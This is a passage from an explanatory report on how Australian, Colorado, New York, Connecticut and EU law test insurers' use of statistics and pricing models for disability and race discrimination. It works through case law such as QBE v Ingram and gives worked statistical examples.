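QBE had told Ingram's family that detailed statistical modelling supported the exclusion. At the hearing, however, it accepted that it had no actuarial data to rely on when it put the exclusion in the policy (Australian Human Rights Commission, 2016, *Guidelines for providers of insurance and superannuation*). QBE produced an actuarial report in 2015, too late to have influenced decisions made in 2011 and 2012. It also pointed to older statistics and asked the tribunal to infer that its staff had considered them. The tribunal refused, because QBE offered no evidence that anyone who drafted or approved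 the policy knew about those statistics.

Some of QBE's statistics also measured prevalence, the share of people who have a condition, when QBE needed incidence, the rate of new cases. They came from a national mental health survey and a government report on mental health services, both of which the tribunal considered credible. But Ingram's policy already excluded existing conditions, so QBE needed to know how many healthy customers would become ill before or during their trips. Suppose that 20% of people have a mental illness and that 2% of healthy people develop one each year. Over the four months between buying a policy and coming home, about 0.7% of healthy customers would become ill, and not all of them would cancel. The 20% figure would overstate the risk about 30 times.

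QBE also argued that covering mental illness would cause it unjustifiable hardship. The tribunal found no proof that the company would have to raise its prices or bear losses. It awarded Ingram A$4,292 for the trip and A$15,000 for hurt and humiliation, almost four years after she fell ill.

### From exclusions to premiums

Ingram challenged an exclusion, not a premium. The tribunal declined to issue a formal declaration against QBE, to avoid suggesting that its decision applied to other insurers. QBE stressed that the ruling depended on the facts of the case and was limited to Victoria.

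The evidential test still matters for premiums, because the exceptions in Victorian and federal law cover the terms on which a company offers insurance, including the price. An insurer that charges a diabetic more would therefore need to have had data and used it when it set the surcharge.

A surcharge leaves the person with cover, which makes it easier to defend than an exclusion, and the Australian Human Rights Commission lists higher premiums among the alternatives an insurer should consider before refusing someone. But a surcharge is harder to defend in one respect, because the insurer also has to justify the amount. Evidence that people with depression cancel more trips might support charging them something extra without supporting an extra 50%.

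### The exceptions in Australia, Britain and the United States

| | Australia | Great Britain | United States (ADA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Actuarial or statistical data, if the insurer can reasonably get any | Information relevant to the risk | No data required by the ADA itself |
| Source | Must be reasonable to rely on | Must be reasonable to rely on | Depends on state law |
| Further condition | The treatment must be reasonable, considering the data and all other relevant factors | The treatment must be reasonable | The practice must fit state insurance law and not be a "subterfuge" to evade the Act |

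Australia's test is the most detailed. The Commission advises insurers to check whether their data are complete, up to date and applicable to the decision, and whether the sample is large enough. An insurer may decide without data only if it could not reasonably obtain any, and the decision must still be reasonable.

An insurer may need more than good statistics about a group. In *QBE v Bassanelli* (2004), QBE had refused all travel insurance to a woman with metastatic breast cancer who wanted to spend six days in Japan and didn't expect the policy to cover her cancer. QBE cited about 50 claims over 20 years in which it had struggled to tell whether an existing illness was the cause. The Federal Court found that this evidence did not relate specifically to her condition and that QBE's decision process was "too formulaic". Another insurer had sold her a policy that excluded existing conditions.

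Insurers can also win these cases. In *Xiros v Fortis*, the court upheld an HIV exclusion in mortgage protection insurance sold in 1995. Fortis had European data showing that fewer than 20% of people survived three years after an AIDS diagnosis. The policy was cheap, voluntary and sold without a medical examination, so adverse selection was a real danger. The Commission warns that an exclusion may stop being reasonable when circumstances change, and HIV treatment has improved greatly since 1995.

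Britain's exception refers to "information", which is broader than data, so a specialist's report on one applicant could satisfy it without any table of claims. This helps insurers assess rare conditions, and it can help applicants who are healthier than average for their diagnosis.

The ADA requires the least evidence from insurers. It lets them classify risks in ways that are "based on or not inconsistent with State law", and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether it regulates the content of policies at all. In *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha* (1999), two health policies capped lifetime benefits for AIDS at $25,000 and $100,000, compared with $1 million for other illnesses. The insurer won even though it conceded that it could not justify the caps actuarially. In *Pallozzi v. Allstate*, decided the same year, another court let a couple sue over a refusal to sell them life insurance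 because of mental illness. New York law required an actuarial basis or relevant experience for such a refusal, so the evidence requirement came from state law. The NAIC's 1979 model regulation contains a similar requirement, but it binds insurers only where a state has adopted it.

### Six claims among 40 people

Rare conditions raise the question of sample size. Suppose an insurer has 40 policyholders with the same condition, and six of them claim in a year. Their claim rate is 15%, compared with 8% for all policyholders, which seems to justify nearly doubling their premium.

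With only 40 people, chance could easily explain the difference. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its ends, p<sub>low</sub> and p<sub>high</sub>, satisfy

P(6 or more claims | p<sub>low</sub>) = 0.025 and P(6 or fewer claims | p<sub>high</sub>) = 0.025

The interval runs from about 6% to 30%, which includes 8%. If these people had the average risk, six or more of them would still claim in about one year in ten. The data therefore don't show that their risk is higher than average, but they don't rule it out either, since a true rate of 25% would also fit. If the insurer had 400 such policyholders and 60 claims, the interval would narrow to about 12% to 19%, and the case for a surcharge would be much stronger.

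Australian courts don't have to use a 95% interval, which is stricter than the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". An insurer could argue, perhaps correctly, that six claims in 40 make a higher risk more likely than not, but those figures don't show that the risk is anywhere near twice the average. The law also requires the sample to be good enough to rely on.

### How a flexible model can hide thin evidence

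A GLM could give the condition its own factor of 15/8, or about 1.9, but the software would normally print a standard error beside it, so an actuary could see how uncertain the factor was. A model made of hundreds of decision trees might put the same 40 people in their own group and predict 15% for them without giving a standard error.

The danger grows with the number of conditions. Suppose an insurer records 200 rare conditions, each with 40 policyholders, and none of them affects the risk. About 19 would still show six or more claims in a given year. A model that fitted the data closely would add large surcharges for all 19, and the insurer could describe each as statistically based.

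Testing the model's overall accuracy would hardly reveal that it overestimates the risk of a small group. If the insurer has 100,000 customers, overestimating the risk of 40 of them by seven percentage points raises the average squared error by less than 0.003%. An insurer needs to check the number of people and claims behind each surcharge, preferably with data from a later year.

Shrinkage reduces the error by pulling estimates for small groups towards a wider average. It works like the credibility formula that Delphi used for employers' health plans:

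estimate = c × group's own rate + (1 − c) × average rate, where c = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the group. The insurer estimates k from how much true claim rates vary between conditions, and k is larger when they vary less. If the rates typically differ from the average by about two percentage points, k is about 160. The 40 policyholders then get a weight of 0.2, and their estimated rate is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 8% = 9.4%. With 400 people and 60 claims, the observed rate would still be 15%, but the larger group would raise the estimate to 13% and increase the surcharge.

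Pooling related conditions or several insurers' records gives an insurer a larger sample, but the data may be less applicable to each applicant. The Actuaries Institute (2020), in *The Australian Anti-Discrimination Acts*, gives the example of "mental health conditions", a category that runs from mild anxiety to life-threatening psychosis. A premium based on the average for the whole category would overcharge people with mild anxiety and undercharge people with psychosis. An insurer that pools conditions may therefore rely on the kind of stereotype that the court rejected in *Bassanelli*.

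### A model's output as evidence

The Actuaries Institute takes "data" to include raw records, models, academic studies and professional interpretation. Under that definition, a model's output can support a surcharge, which seems right because an actuarial table is also the result of analysis. But a predicted rate of 15% is only as reliable as the insurance claims it is based on, and a tribunal could ask to see them.

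Under *Ingram*, an insurer must also be able to show what it relied on when it quoted a price. An insurer that retrains its model every month should therefore keep each version, its training data and a record of who approved it. Otherwise it may be unable to show this. Running a new analysis after someone complains would repeat QBE's mistake.

A detailed model may account for individual differences better than a printed table. It can distinguish well-controlled diabetes from diabetes with kidney damage, while a table might add the same surcharge for both. But it can't use information it has no field for, such as a specialist's letter about an unusual case. Consumer groups argue in the Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Supplementary Submission to the Life Code Review* (2026) that insurers may not ignore personal circumstances by choosing not to ask about them. If so, an insurer that prices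 automatically needs a way for a person to review such evidence and change the result.

A 2026 review of the life insurers' code of practice proposed that insurers give customers a plain-English summary of the statistics behind underwriting decisions. The Council of Australian Life Insurers (2026), in *Life Insurance Code of Practice Independent Review*, objected that decisions combine probabilistic modelling, medical evidence, claims experience and judgement, which do not form a single dataset that anyone could usefully summarise for a customer. It offered to explain the main factors instead. An applicant who learns only that "depression" was a factor can't tell whether the insurer has 40 cases or 40,000, although a statistical summary might confuse many customers. An insurer that can't reconstruct its evidence for a customer may also struggle to do so for a tribunal.

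### The worry that rare conditions would become uninsurable

Insurers can reply that there are thousands of rare conditions and that few companies will ever have enough claims to produce reliable statistics on each. If the law required those statistics for every condition, insurers might have to charge the standard price for risks they couldn't measure, or stop selling the product.

None of the three countries' laws goes that far. Australian insurers can use medical opinion and foreign studies, and they can use other relevant factors when they cannot obtain adequate data. The Commission accepts that some risks are too high or too uncertain to insure, but it does not consider a lack of data a sufficient reason to refuse someone whom it would otherwise be reasonable to cover.

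Charging the standard price also costs little while a group is small. If the 40 policyholders do claim at 15%, at A$5,000 a claim, their extra cost is 40 × 0.07 × A$5,000 = A$14,000 a year, or 14 cents for each of 100,000 customers. If the low price attracted 4,000 people with the condition, the cost would rise to about A$13 per customer, but the insurer would then have plenty of claims data to justify a surcharge. The Actuaries Institute suggests small pilots to collect such data. It also notes that insurers who exclude a condition stop collecting the claims data they would need to defend the exclusion.

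This answer works better for travel insurance than for life insurance. In life insurance, deaths take years to accumulate, the sums are larger, and an insurer may commit to a price long before it learns that the price was too low.

### Mental health and the Australian reforms of 2025 and 2026

Mental health cover is now the main dispute in Australian life insurance. Peter Kell, who led the independent review of the insurers' code, published 85 recommendations on 30 June 2026. He would ban standard policies that exclude all mental illness, even if an insurer could defend the exclusion under disability law (Libatique, 2026, *Life insurers allowed to limit, not drop, mental health cover*). The ban would include policies that let customers opt out of such cover. Insurers could still apply narrower limits if they had documented actuarial or statistical support. They would have to review those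 limits at least every three years, according to Riskinfo's *Independent Review Calls for 85 Life Code Reforms* (2026).

Kell had legal advice that insurers can limit mental health cover in standard contracts if they meet one of the exceptions. The consumer groups think this is very unlikely to be lawful, because a standard clause applies before anyone has looked at the individual. Kell did not settle the disagreement. His proposal would at least make insurers write down their evidence in advance, which QBE failed to do. But a limit based on a three-year-old analysis could still be out of date, and the consumer groups want annual reviews.

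Life insurers responded on 30 September with voluntary commitments on mental health cover and claims, but deferred important product questions until mid-2027 (Libatique, 2026, *Life insurers commit to Code changes while deferring hardest questions*). The life insurer TAL expects the revised code to take effect in mid-2028 (TAL, 2026, *Life Insurance Code of Practice Review*).

The federal government is also reviewing the Disability Discrimination Act and received more than 1,100 submissions between August and November 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Review of the Disability Discrimination Act*. In its *Submission to the Disability Discrimination Act 1992 Review* (2025), the Justice and Equity Centre asked for the Act's exemptions to be removed or applied as narrowly as possible. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Disability Discrimination Act review* (2025)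 proposes a duty to prevent discrimination before anyone complains. Such a duty could require insurers to check the evidence for a surcharge before charging it, instead of waiting for a customer like Ingram to spend years challenging it. Parliament has already restricted life insurers' use of genetic test results, but the Commission says other insurance practices still need a broader review.

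## Colorado's test for unfair discrimination by insurers' models

Colorado has tried to make insurers examine their own models before a customer complains, whereas nobody examined QBE's statistics until Ingram went to a tribunal. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169*, approved in July 2021, targets external consumer data, meaning information from outside the traditional application, such as credit scores, shopping habits and court records. It requires the state's insurance commissioner to write rules for testing whether such data, and models that use them, discriminate unfairly. More than five years later, Colorado has rules on how insurers must supervise these models but none on how to test them.

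### A definition in three parts

The Act forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly based on disability, race, colour, religion, sex, sexual orientation, how people identify or express their gender, or their ethnic or national origin. In the Colorado General Assembly's *Typed Text of Testimony Submitted* (2021), the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition complained that the Senate had removed "disability" from the bill, but the final Act includes it.

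For external data, the definition of unfair discrimination has three parts. The data or the model must correlate with a protected trait. Using them must produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait. That outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

Suppose a life insurer charges more to people with low credit scores. Disabled applicants have lower scores on average, perhaps because illness left them in debt, so they pay 12% more. If their death rates justify only a 7% increase, the other five percentage points could be unfair discrimination, even though the insurer never used disability as a rating factor. Colorado's definition starts from harm to a group, as equality law does, but lets the insurer justify the harm by showing that the group costs more to insure.

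The Act sets no numerical threshold for "disproportionately" or "reasonable". The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade body, objected to this in 2021 and wanted an objective standard like the four-fifths rule in US employment law. An employer that hires 60% of majority applicants and 50% of minority applicants passes that rule, because 50 is more than four-fifths of 60. The objection was reasonable, but legislators left the details of testing to the commissioner.

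### Medical facts inside and outside the test

Life, annuity, long-term care and disability insurers don't have to test an individual's medical, family history or disability information for unfair discrimination if it has a direct relationship to illness, death or longevity under sound actuarial principles. This exemption doesn't apply if the information is part of a model that also uses external data.

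A model that priced the 45-year-old woman's life insurance from her diabetes, her operation and her mother's cancer would therefore need no test. If the insurer added her credit score, the test would cover the whole model, including the three medical facts. A mortality score that mixes prescriptions and medical claims with credit data, like the one Munich Re describes, would also need testing.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a 2023 proposal for testing life insurers, listed the traditional factors in more detail.

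| Fact in a life insurer's model | Status under the 2023 draft |
|---|---|
| Illness, surgery, disability or family history given on the application | Traditional |
| Prescription history | Traditional |
| Data from MIB, an exchange through which insurers share information about past applicants | Traditional |
| Medical claims and electronic health records | Not named, but traditional if they are a digital form of a listed fact |
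| Biometric data, or readings from a fitness watch | External |
| A risk score built from credit or shopping records | External |

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) asked the Division to add medical claims and electronic health records to the traditional list. It also objected to the word "direct", which might suggest that a fact has to cause death. A mother's cancer can predict her daughter's death without causing it, so a strict reading could bring family history back into the test.

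### Governance duties under Regulation 10-1-1

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* sets out how insurers must supervise external data. The original version took effect for life insurers in November 2023. An amendment adopted in August 2025 extended it to private car insurance and health benefit plans from 15 October.

An insurer that uses external data must keep an up-to-date inventory of the data and models, including each version and its purpose. Its board or a board committee must oversee the system, and a group drawn from departments such as legal, actuarial and data science must help run it. The insurer must monitor whether each model's performance changes over time. It must also give people who receive an adverse decision enough information to act on it. The insurer remains responsible for meeting these requirements if it buys a score from another company.

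| | Life insurers | Car insurers and health benefit plans |
|---|---|---|
| Progress report | 1 June 2024 | 1 December 2025 |
| First yearly compliance report | 1 December 2024 | 1 July 2026 |

An officer must sign the compliance report, which can be at most ten pages. An insurer that can't confirm compliance must submit a plan to correct the problem. Insurers that use no external data must have an officer confirm this every year. Under the Act, documents that insurers give the Division are confidential and can't be used as evidence in private lawsuits, so a customer like Ingram could not rely on them.

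The regulation asks insurers to look for unfair discrimination by race only, although the Act also protects disability, sex and other traits.

For health benefit plans, the regulation excludes a person's medical records from external data. Health insurers can't set most individual premiums by health, but the regulation also covers other decisions, such as whether to approve treatment. A doctor or other provider must take final responsibility when a model that uses external data informs a decision to refuse or change requested care. A model that uses only medical records falls outside these duties. This is odd because the regulation might not cover a model that the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative cited as one reason to support the bill. That model, from the 2019 study of care-management scores, predicted cost from insurance claims, which might count as medical records.

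### The draft test for life insurers

The 2023 draft would have required life insurers to run a yearly test in up to four steps.

1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity as Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white.
2. Compare approval rates using logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. If a group's rate differs from that of white applicants with a p-value below 0.05, check whether the gap is at least five percentage points.
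3. Compare premiums per $1,000 of cover using linear regression. If a difference from white customers has a p-value below 0.05, check whether the group's rate is at least 5% above the average for all policies.
4. If either gap reaches its threshold, look for the external facts responsible.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were treated alike. In the second and third steps, the insurer could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use, but not health.

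Insurers seldom know applicants' race, so the first step uses Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines names and location. For each racial group it calculates

P(race | names, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in her area. The odds that she is Black are (0.4/0.6) × 2 × 3 = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

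An insurer can use the 80% probability directly or count her as Black. The American Academy of Actuaries warned that this choice and the choice of census data could change the outcome of the test. Suppose 80% of the people the insurer counts as Black are Black, as are 5% of those it counts as white. If the errors are unrelated to price, the measured gap is 75% of the true one. A true gap of 6% would be measured as 4.5%, and the insurer would avoid further testing.

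### Health history and the premium threshold

The actuaries also asked why health history was not among the facts that an insurer could hold equal. Suppose an insurer charges $2.00 per $1,000 of cover and adds $1.50 for diabetes. One in ten of its customers is Black and the rest are white, and 20% of Black customers and 10% of white customers have diabetes. Black customers pay $2.30 on average, about 6% more than the $2.17 average for all customers. The insurer would have to proceed to the fourth step even if its external data contributed nothing to the gap.

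Leaving health out makes sense for a first screening, because holding every rating factor equal would hide almost any difference between groups. But the gap alone can't show unfair discrimination under the Act. The Act also requires the outcome to be out of proportion to losses, and none of the draft's four steps used data on deaths.

In the fourth step, the insurer would regress the premium on all its external and traditional facts, then repeat the regression with estimated race added. If the coefficient of any external fact changed, the draft would treat that fact as unfairly discriminatory and require the insurer to fix the problem. The draft did not apply this rule to medical facts, so a diabetes surcharge could trigger the fourth step but could not be found unfairly discriminatory under it.

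### Why the fourth step can miss a proxy

The fourth step tests the price when it should test claims. In the earlier surgery example, the unaware price was €1,780, plus €1,100 for people who had had surgery. Of that surcharge, €100 came from the higher cost of insuring women. A regression of the price on surgery gives a coefficient of €1,100, and adding sex doesn't change it, because surgery already explains the price completely. A regression of claims on surgery would detect the proxy, because adding sex would lower the coefficient from €1,100 to €1,000.

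| Quantity the regression explains | Surgery coefficient without sex | Surgery coefficient with sex |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1,100 | €1,100 |
| Claims | €1,100 | €1,000 |

The same could happen if the fact were a shopping record and the protected characteristic were race. An insurer that sets prices simply by adding up surcharges could pass the fourth step no matter how much its external data revealed about race.

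Insurers more often multiply factors than add them, so a linear regression fits their prices imperfectly, and adding race will usually change some coefficients a little. The draft set no minimum change, so an external fact would fail the test over a difference of a fraction of a cent. The American Academy of Actuaries noted that adding any variable to a regression often changes the other coefficients, and offered to help set a threshold.

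In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission used regressions of claims to study whether credit-based scores acted as proxies for race in car insurance, according to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026). A life insurer would have to use deaths instead of claims.

### No testing rule by late 2026

The Division released its draft for comment in September 2023 and planned to receive the first results in April 2024. According to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025), the American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version in June 2024. The Division adopted neither its own draft nor the Council's version.

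Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to describe their quantitative tests in their yearly reports. The Division first waived this requirement for life insurers' reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. The bulletin it reissued on 10 June 2026 extends the waiver until the Division adopts testing rules for each type of insurance, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. There was no sign of such a rule by early December 2026.

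The Act's general ban on unfair discrimination applies even without a test, because it doesn't depend on new rules. The commissioner can also investigate any insurer's model. But the Act's specific ban on discriminatory uses of external data applies "pursuant to rules", and insurers have no official threshold for judging their own results.

### Standard errors for a price with no randomness

If Colorado adopts a test, it will have to decide how to measure statistical uncertainty. Huang and Hooker show that the usual method is wrong when a model always returns the same price for the same facts.

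An ordinary regression treats the difference between an actual price and the fitted price as random noise. A pricing model has no such noise. The difference, called a residual, exists because the auditor's equation is simpler than the insurer's formula. It may be larger in some areas or for some groups, which the usual standard error ignores. The two formulas for the uncertainty of the coefficients are

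usual: s²(XᵀX)⁻¹

corrected: (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub>² x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>ᵀ) (XᵀX)⁻¹

Here x<sub>i</sub> holds the facts about quote i, X is the table of all those facts, r<sub>i</sub> is the quote's residual and s² is the average squared residual. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries. The corrected formula pairs each residual with the facts about its own quote, so it allows for larger errors in some groups than in others. Statisticians already use it for ordinary data with uneven noise.

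Huang and Hooker applied the correction to 34 Illinois car insurers, using quotes that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, at addresses in 923 postal areas. Huang and Hooker classed 104 of these areas as "minority" because at least half their residents were not white. The correct standard error for the minority gap ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual one, so a simple safety margin would not have fixed the problem.

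### The gaps at 34 car insurers

All 34 insurers charged more in minority areas, even after accounting for each area's average claims and whether the area was in Chicago. The gaps ranged from $34 to $158 a year, or 9% to 43%.

Under Colorado's draft, an insurer would pass if its gap was not statistically significant. Huang and Hooker instead use equivalence testing, in which the insurer must show that its gap is small. An insurer passes if the whole confidence interval lies within a set tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the result is "insufficient information".

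The choice of test matters for small insurers. Suppose an insurer approves 24 of 30 Black applicants, or 80%, and 90% of several thousand white applicants. With so few Black applicants, the p-value is about 0.07, and the draft would require no further testing of approvals. A 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points. The insurer would need more data before it could pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of five points.

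All 34 car insurers failed Huang and Hooker's test, which required the premium gap to be at most 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and also within a ratio based on the four-fifths rule. Based on their published confidence intervals, 17 of the insurers would have passed if only the ratio had counted. A regulator's choice of tolerance can therefore matter more than its choice of standard error.

### Proxy discrimination under the corrected formula

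Huang and Hooker also tested for proxy discrimination by measuring how much the coefficient of average area claims changed when they added the minority label. The variance of a change between two coefficients, b and b′, is

Var(b − b′) = Var(b) + Var(b′) − 2 Cov(b, b′)

The standard method, as the paper describes it, treats the two regressions as independent and omits the covariance term. But their coefficients are correlated because both regressions use the same prices. Including the term made the standard error 92% smaller on average. For Farmers Automobile, the coefficient changed by 22.2%, which is 1.07 standard errors under the usual formula and could easily be due to chance. Under the corrected formula, the same change is 12.59 standard errors.

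| | Usual formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers with a statistically significant change | 0 | 34 |
| Insurers that also had a change above 10% | 0 | 16 |

The researchers chose the 10% cut-off themselves. Geico Indemnity, at 10.2%, was flagged as a proxy discriminator, while Metropolitan Group, at 9.3%, was not.

The proxy results add less to the price gaps than the table suggests. By the algebra of regression,

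change in coefficient = minority gap × d

where d measures how strongly average claims predict whether an area is a minority one, after allowing for Chicago. Nearly the same areas appear in every insurer's data, so d is about 0.09 for all of them. A company with a clear minority gap will therefore also show a clear change in the coefficient. The results show that the usual formula can miss such a change, but they are not separate evidence that average claims act as a proxy for race.

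James Lynch of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, disputed that the gaps are overcharges when he criticised ProPublica's study in testimony to Colorado legislators in 2021. He argued that if insurers overcharged minority areas, they would pay out a smaller share of premiums there as claims. In Chicago, they paid out 55% in minority areas and 53.8% elsewhere. In the rest of Illinois, they paid out 57.2% in minority areas, only slightly less than elsewhere.

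Lynch's figures cover real premiums and claims, but they combine many insurers, so they could hide overcharging by some of them. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that their measure of risk is a state average from 2012–2014 that doesn't capture each insurer's own losses, and that rating factors they didn't observe may explain part of the gaps. The dollar amounts are therefore weak evidence of overcharging, but the correction to the standard errors doesn't depend on them.

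### From car quotes to medical histories

The correction also applies to life insurance models that return a fixed premium for a given medical history. Where a human underwriter can change the price, identical applications may get different premiums, but the corrected formula for a single regression still works.

ProPublica's car insurance audit, which kept the driver the same and changed the address, is harder to copy for life insurance. A life insurer might quote the same diabetic applicant the same price from 923 addresses, but groups could still pay different amounts on average because their members have different medical histories. To measure those differences, an auditor would need the records of real applicants, which insurers keep confidential.

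The auditor would then have to decide which illnesses to hold equal. In the earlier diabetes example, holding diabetes equal would remove the gap between Black and white customers, while ignoring diabetes would leave the gap unchanged. Neither result shows whether the $1.50 surcharge is too high.

Car insurers can also compare prices with claims more easily than health or life insurers can. Medical costs have the flaw that the 2019 study found, and a life insurer with few deaths among Black diabetics could not estimate their risk precisely, whichever standard error it used.

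### Why names and addresses don't reveal disability

BIFSG can estimate race because names and neighbourhoods differ between racial groups and the census publishes figures on both. Names reveal almost nothing about disability, and addresses reveal little. Suppose 20% of adults in one area are disabled and 10% in another, and nothing else affects prices. If disabled people paid 30% more than others, average prices in the two areas would differ by only about 3%.

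A life insurer already asks about illness, so it could use its medical records instead, but a diagnosis doesn't always show whether someone is disabled. A simple comparison of premiums would also mostly pick up medical surcharges, which the Act generally exempts from testing when the insurer uses no external data.

A more useful test would measure the effect of the external data by pricing each applicant with and without the credit score, to see whether the score raises premiums more for disabled people than for others with similar policies. The insurer could then check whether disabled people who pay a given premium die at the rate that the premium implies, as in the multicalibration test that Denuit and colleagues propose. Colorado's draft contained neither check. The Cross-Disability Coalition got disability included in the Act, but the state has not yet proposed a way for life insurers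 to test for discrimination against disabled people.

### New York and Connecticut

New York's Department of Financial Services set out its expectations in a 2024 circular letter to insurers. The version it proposed that January covered all protected classes, while Colorado's draft covered only race and ethnicity. According to Huang and Hooker, New York's proposal meant insurers would have to identify the variables that cause differences between groups and show that none acts as an unlawful proxy.

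The proposal suggested several measures, including the ratio of one group's approval rate to another's, but did not specify whether insurers should first adjust for differences in risk. This flexibility could help an insurer test for disability discrimination, but it could also lead two insurers to different conclusions about the same model. Approval rates of 50% and 60% would satisfy a four-fifths rule, but under Colorado's draft the ten-percentage-point gap would lead to further testing if it were statistically significant.

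Connecticut's existing guidance expects insurers to have governance systems for AI. A new proposal would also require ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. Insurers would also need a way to stop an AI system from taking unauthorised actions.

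## The EU AI Act's rules for life and health insurance pricing

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Insurers may use these systems but must check and document them. The rules apply whatever data the systems use, whereas Colorado exempts most medical facts from testing unless a life insurer's model combines them with external data. The duties begin on 2 December 2027, and it remains unclear whether they will apply to generalized linear models, which actuaries have used for decades.

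### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses of AI, and point 5(c) concerns life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains this point in paragraphs 310 to 321. Like the draft, the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

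The draft defines risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover, and on what terms, which is roughly what insurers call underwriting. Pricing means the methods and criteria that determine the premium. A system that does either is high-risk, even if it also has other uses. A model that accepts or rejects applicants without calculating a price is therefore high-risk.

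| Insurance or task | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Life insurance | Yes |
| Health insurance, including accident and sickness cover | Yes |
| Private long-term care insurance | Yes |
| Credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies | Yes |
| Personal pensions | Yes, if they can significantly affect someone's livelihood in old age |
| Motor and home insurance | No |
| Insurance-based investment products | No |
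| Handling claims on a health policy | No |
| Designing a life insurance product without assessing individuals | No |

The draft doesn't name travel insurance. Cover for medical bills abroad could count as sickness insurance, but cover for a cancelled trip, like Ingram's, probably would not.

PensionsEurope (2026) objects that Annex III doesn't mention pensions and that guidelines should not add them. The objection is strong because the draft guidelines describe the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive. Counting long-term care insurance as a form of health insurance is easier to defend.

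One of the draft's examples closely resembles the 45-year-old woman's application. An AI system uses mortality tables and an applicant's age, health status, family history, lifestyle and occupation to estimate the chance of death. The insurer uses this estimate in deciding whether to accept the applicant and on what conditions. In another example, a system predicts the yearly medical cost of a risk group and adds expenses and profit to set the premium for the group's members. Both systems are high-risk.

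The distinction between assessing a person and designing a product could matter a great deal to people with an illness. QBE excluded mental illness through a standard clause that applied to every customer. If an AI system recommended a similar clause for a life insurance policy, this would seem to count as product design under the draft, because the system would not have assessed anyone's individual risk.

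An insurer can't avoid the high-risk classification by having an underwriter approve each result, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only minor tasks, such as narrow procedural work, but not if they profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their health. Most models that price life insurance for individuals probably do this. European actuaries asked for practical guidance on this point in their comments on the draft guidelines, which are summarised in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026).

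### What insurers have to do

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds its own model is both.

The provider must use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to prevent them. For a model trained on medical costs, this could mean checking whether some groups have low costs because they are healthy or because they can't get treatment.

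The system must also allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing it need to understand its limits and be able to override its results or stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to review every application. Hadjistyllis reports that actuaries want their existing duty to sign off on models to count as oversight. But an actuary who approves a tariff doesn't see individual applications, so someone else would need the power to override a result.

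*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains that the insurer must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. In the assessment, the insurer must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to them, and state what it will do if those risks materialise.

The Act doesn't prescribe a method for rating the risks, so insurers can choose their own. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes one possible method, from an ethics note for EU-funded researchers that isn't official guidance. The method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to repair. An insurer using it could not offset a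 high risk of discrimination with a low risk to privacy.

Article 86 also gives a person the right to an explanation if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The insurer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The 45-year-old woman could learn that diabetes accounts for most of her surcharge, but the Act doesn't clearly entitle her to the statistics that would show whether 75% is the right amount.

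### What the Act leaves to other laws

The European Commission stresses in its draft that classifying a system as high-risk does not prohibit its use. An insurer can still charge a diabetic more, or refuse to insure her, if no other law prevents it.

The Act also doesn't require insurers to use a particular fairness criterion. In the earlier surgery example, one insurer might charge people who have had surgery the unaware price of €2,880, while another might remove the inference about sex and charge €2,800. Both could document their data, look for bias and explain the result to customers. The first insurer might still be breaking the law, depending on how courts interpret the EU ban on sex as a rating factor.

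EU directives prohibit discrimination based on race or sex in the sale of insurance, but protection against disability discrimination in insurance comes mainly from national law. An insurer whose bias check shows that disabled customers pay more will therefore have to judge the result under each country's law.

### Limits on the use of health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, still applies alongside the AI Act, with narrow exceptions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended wording.

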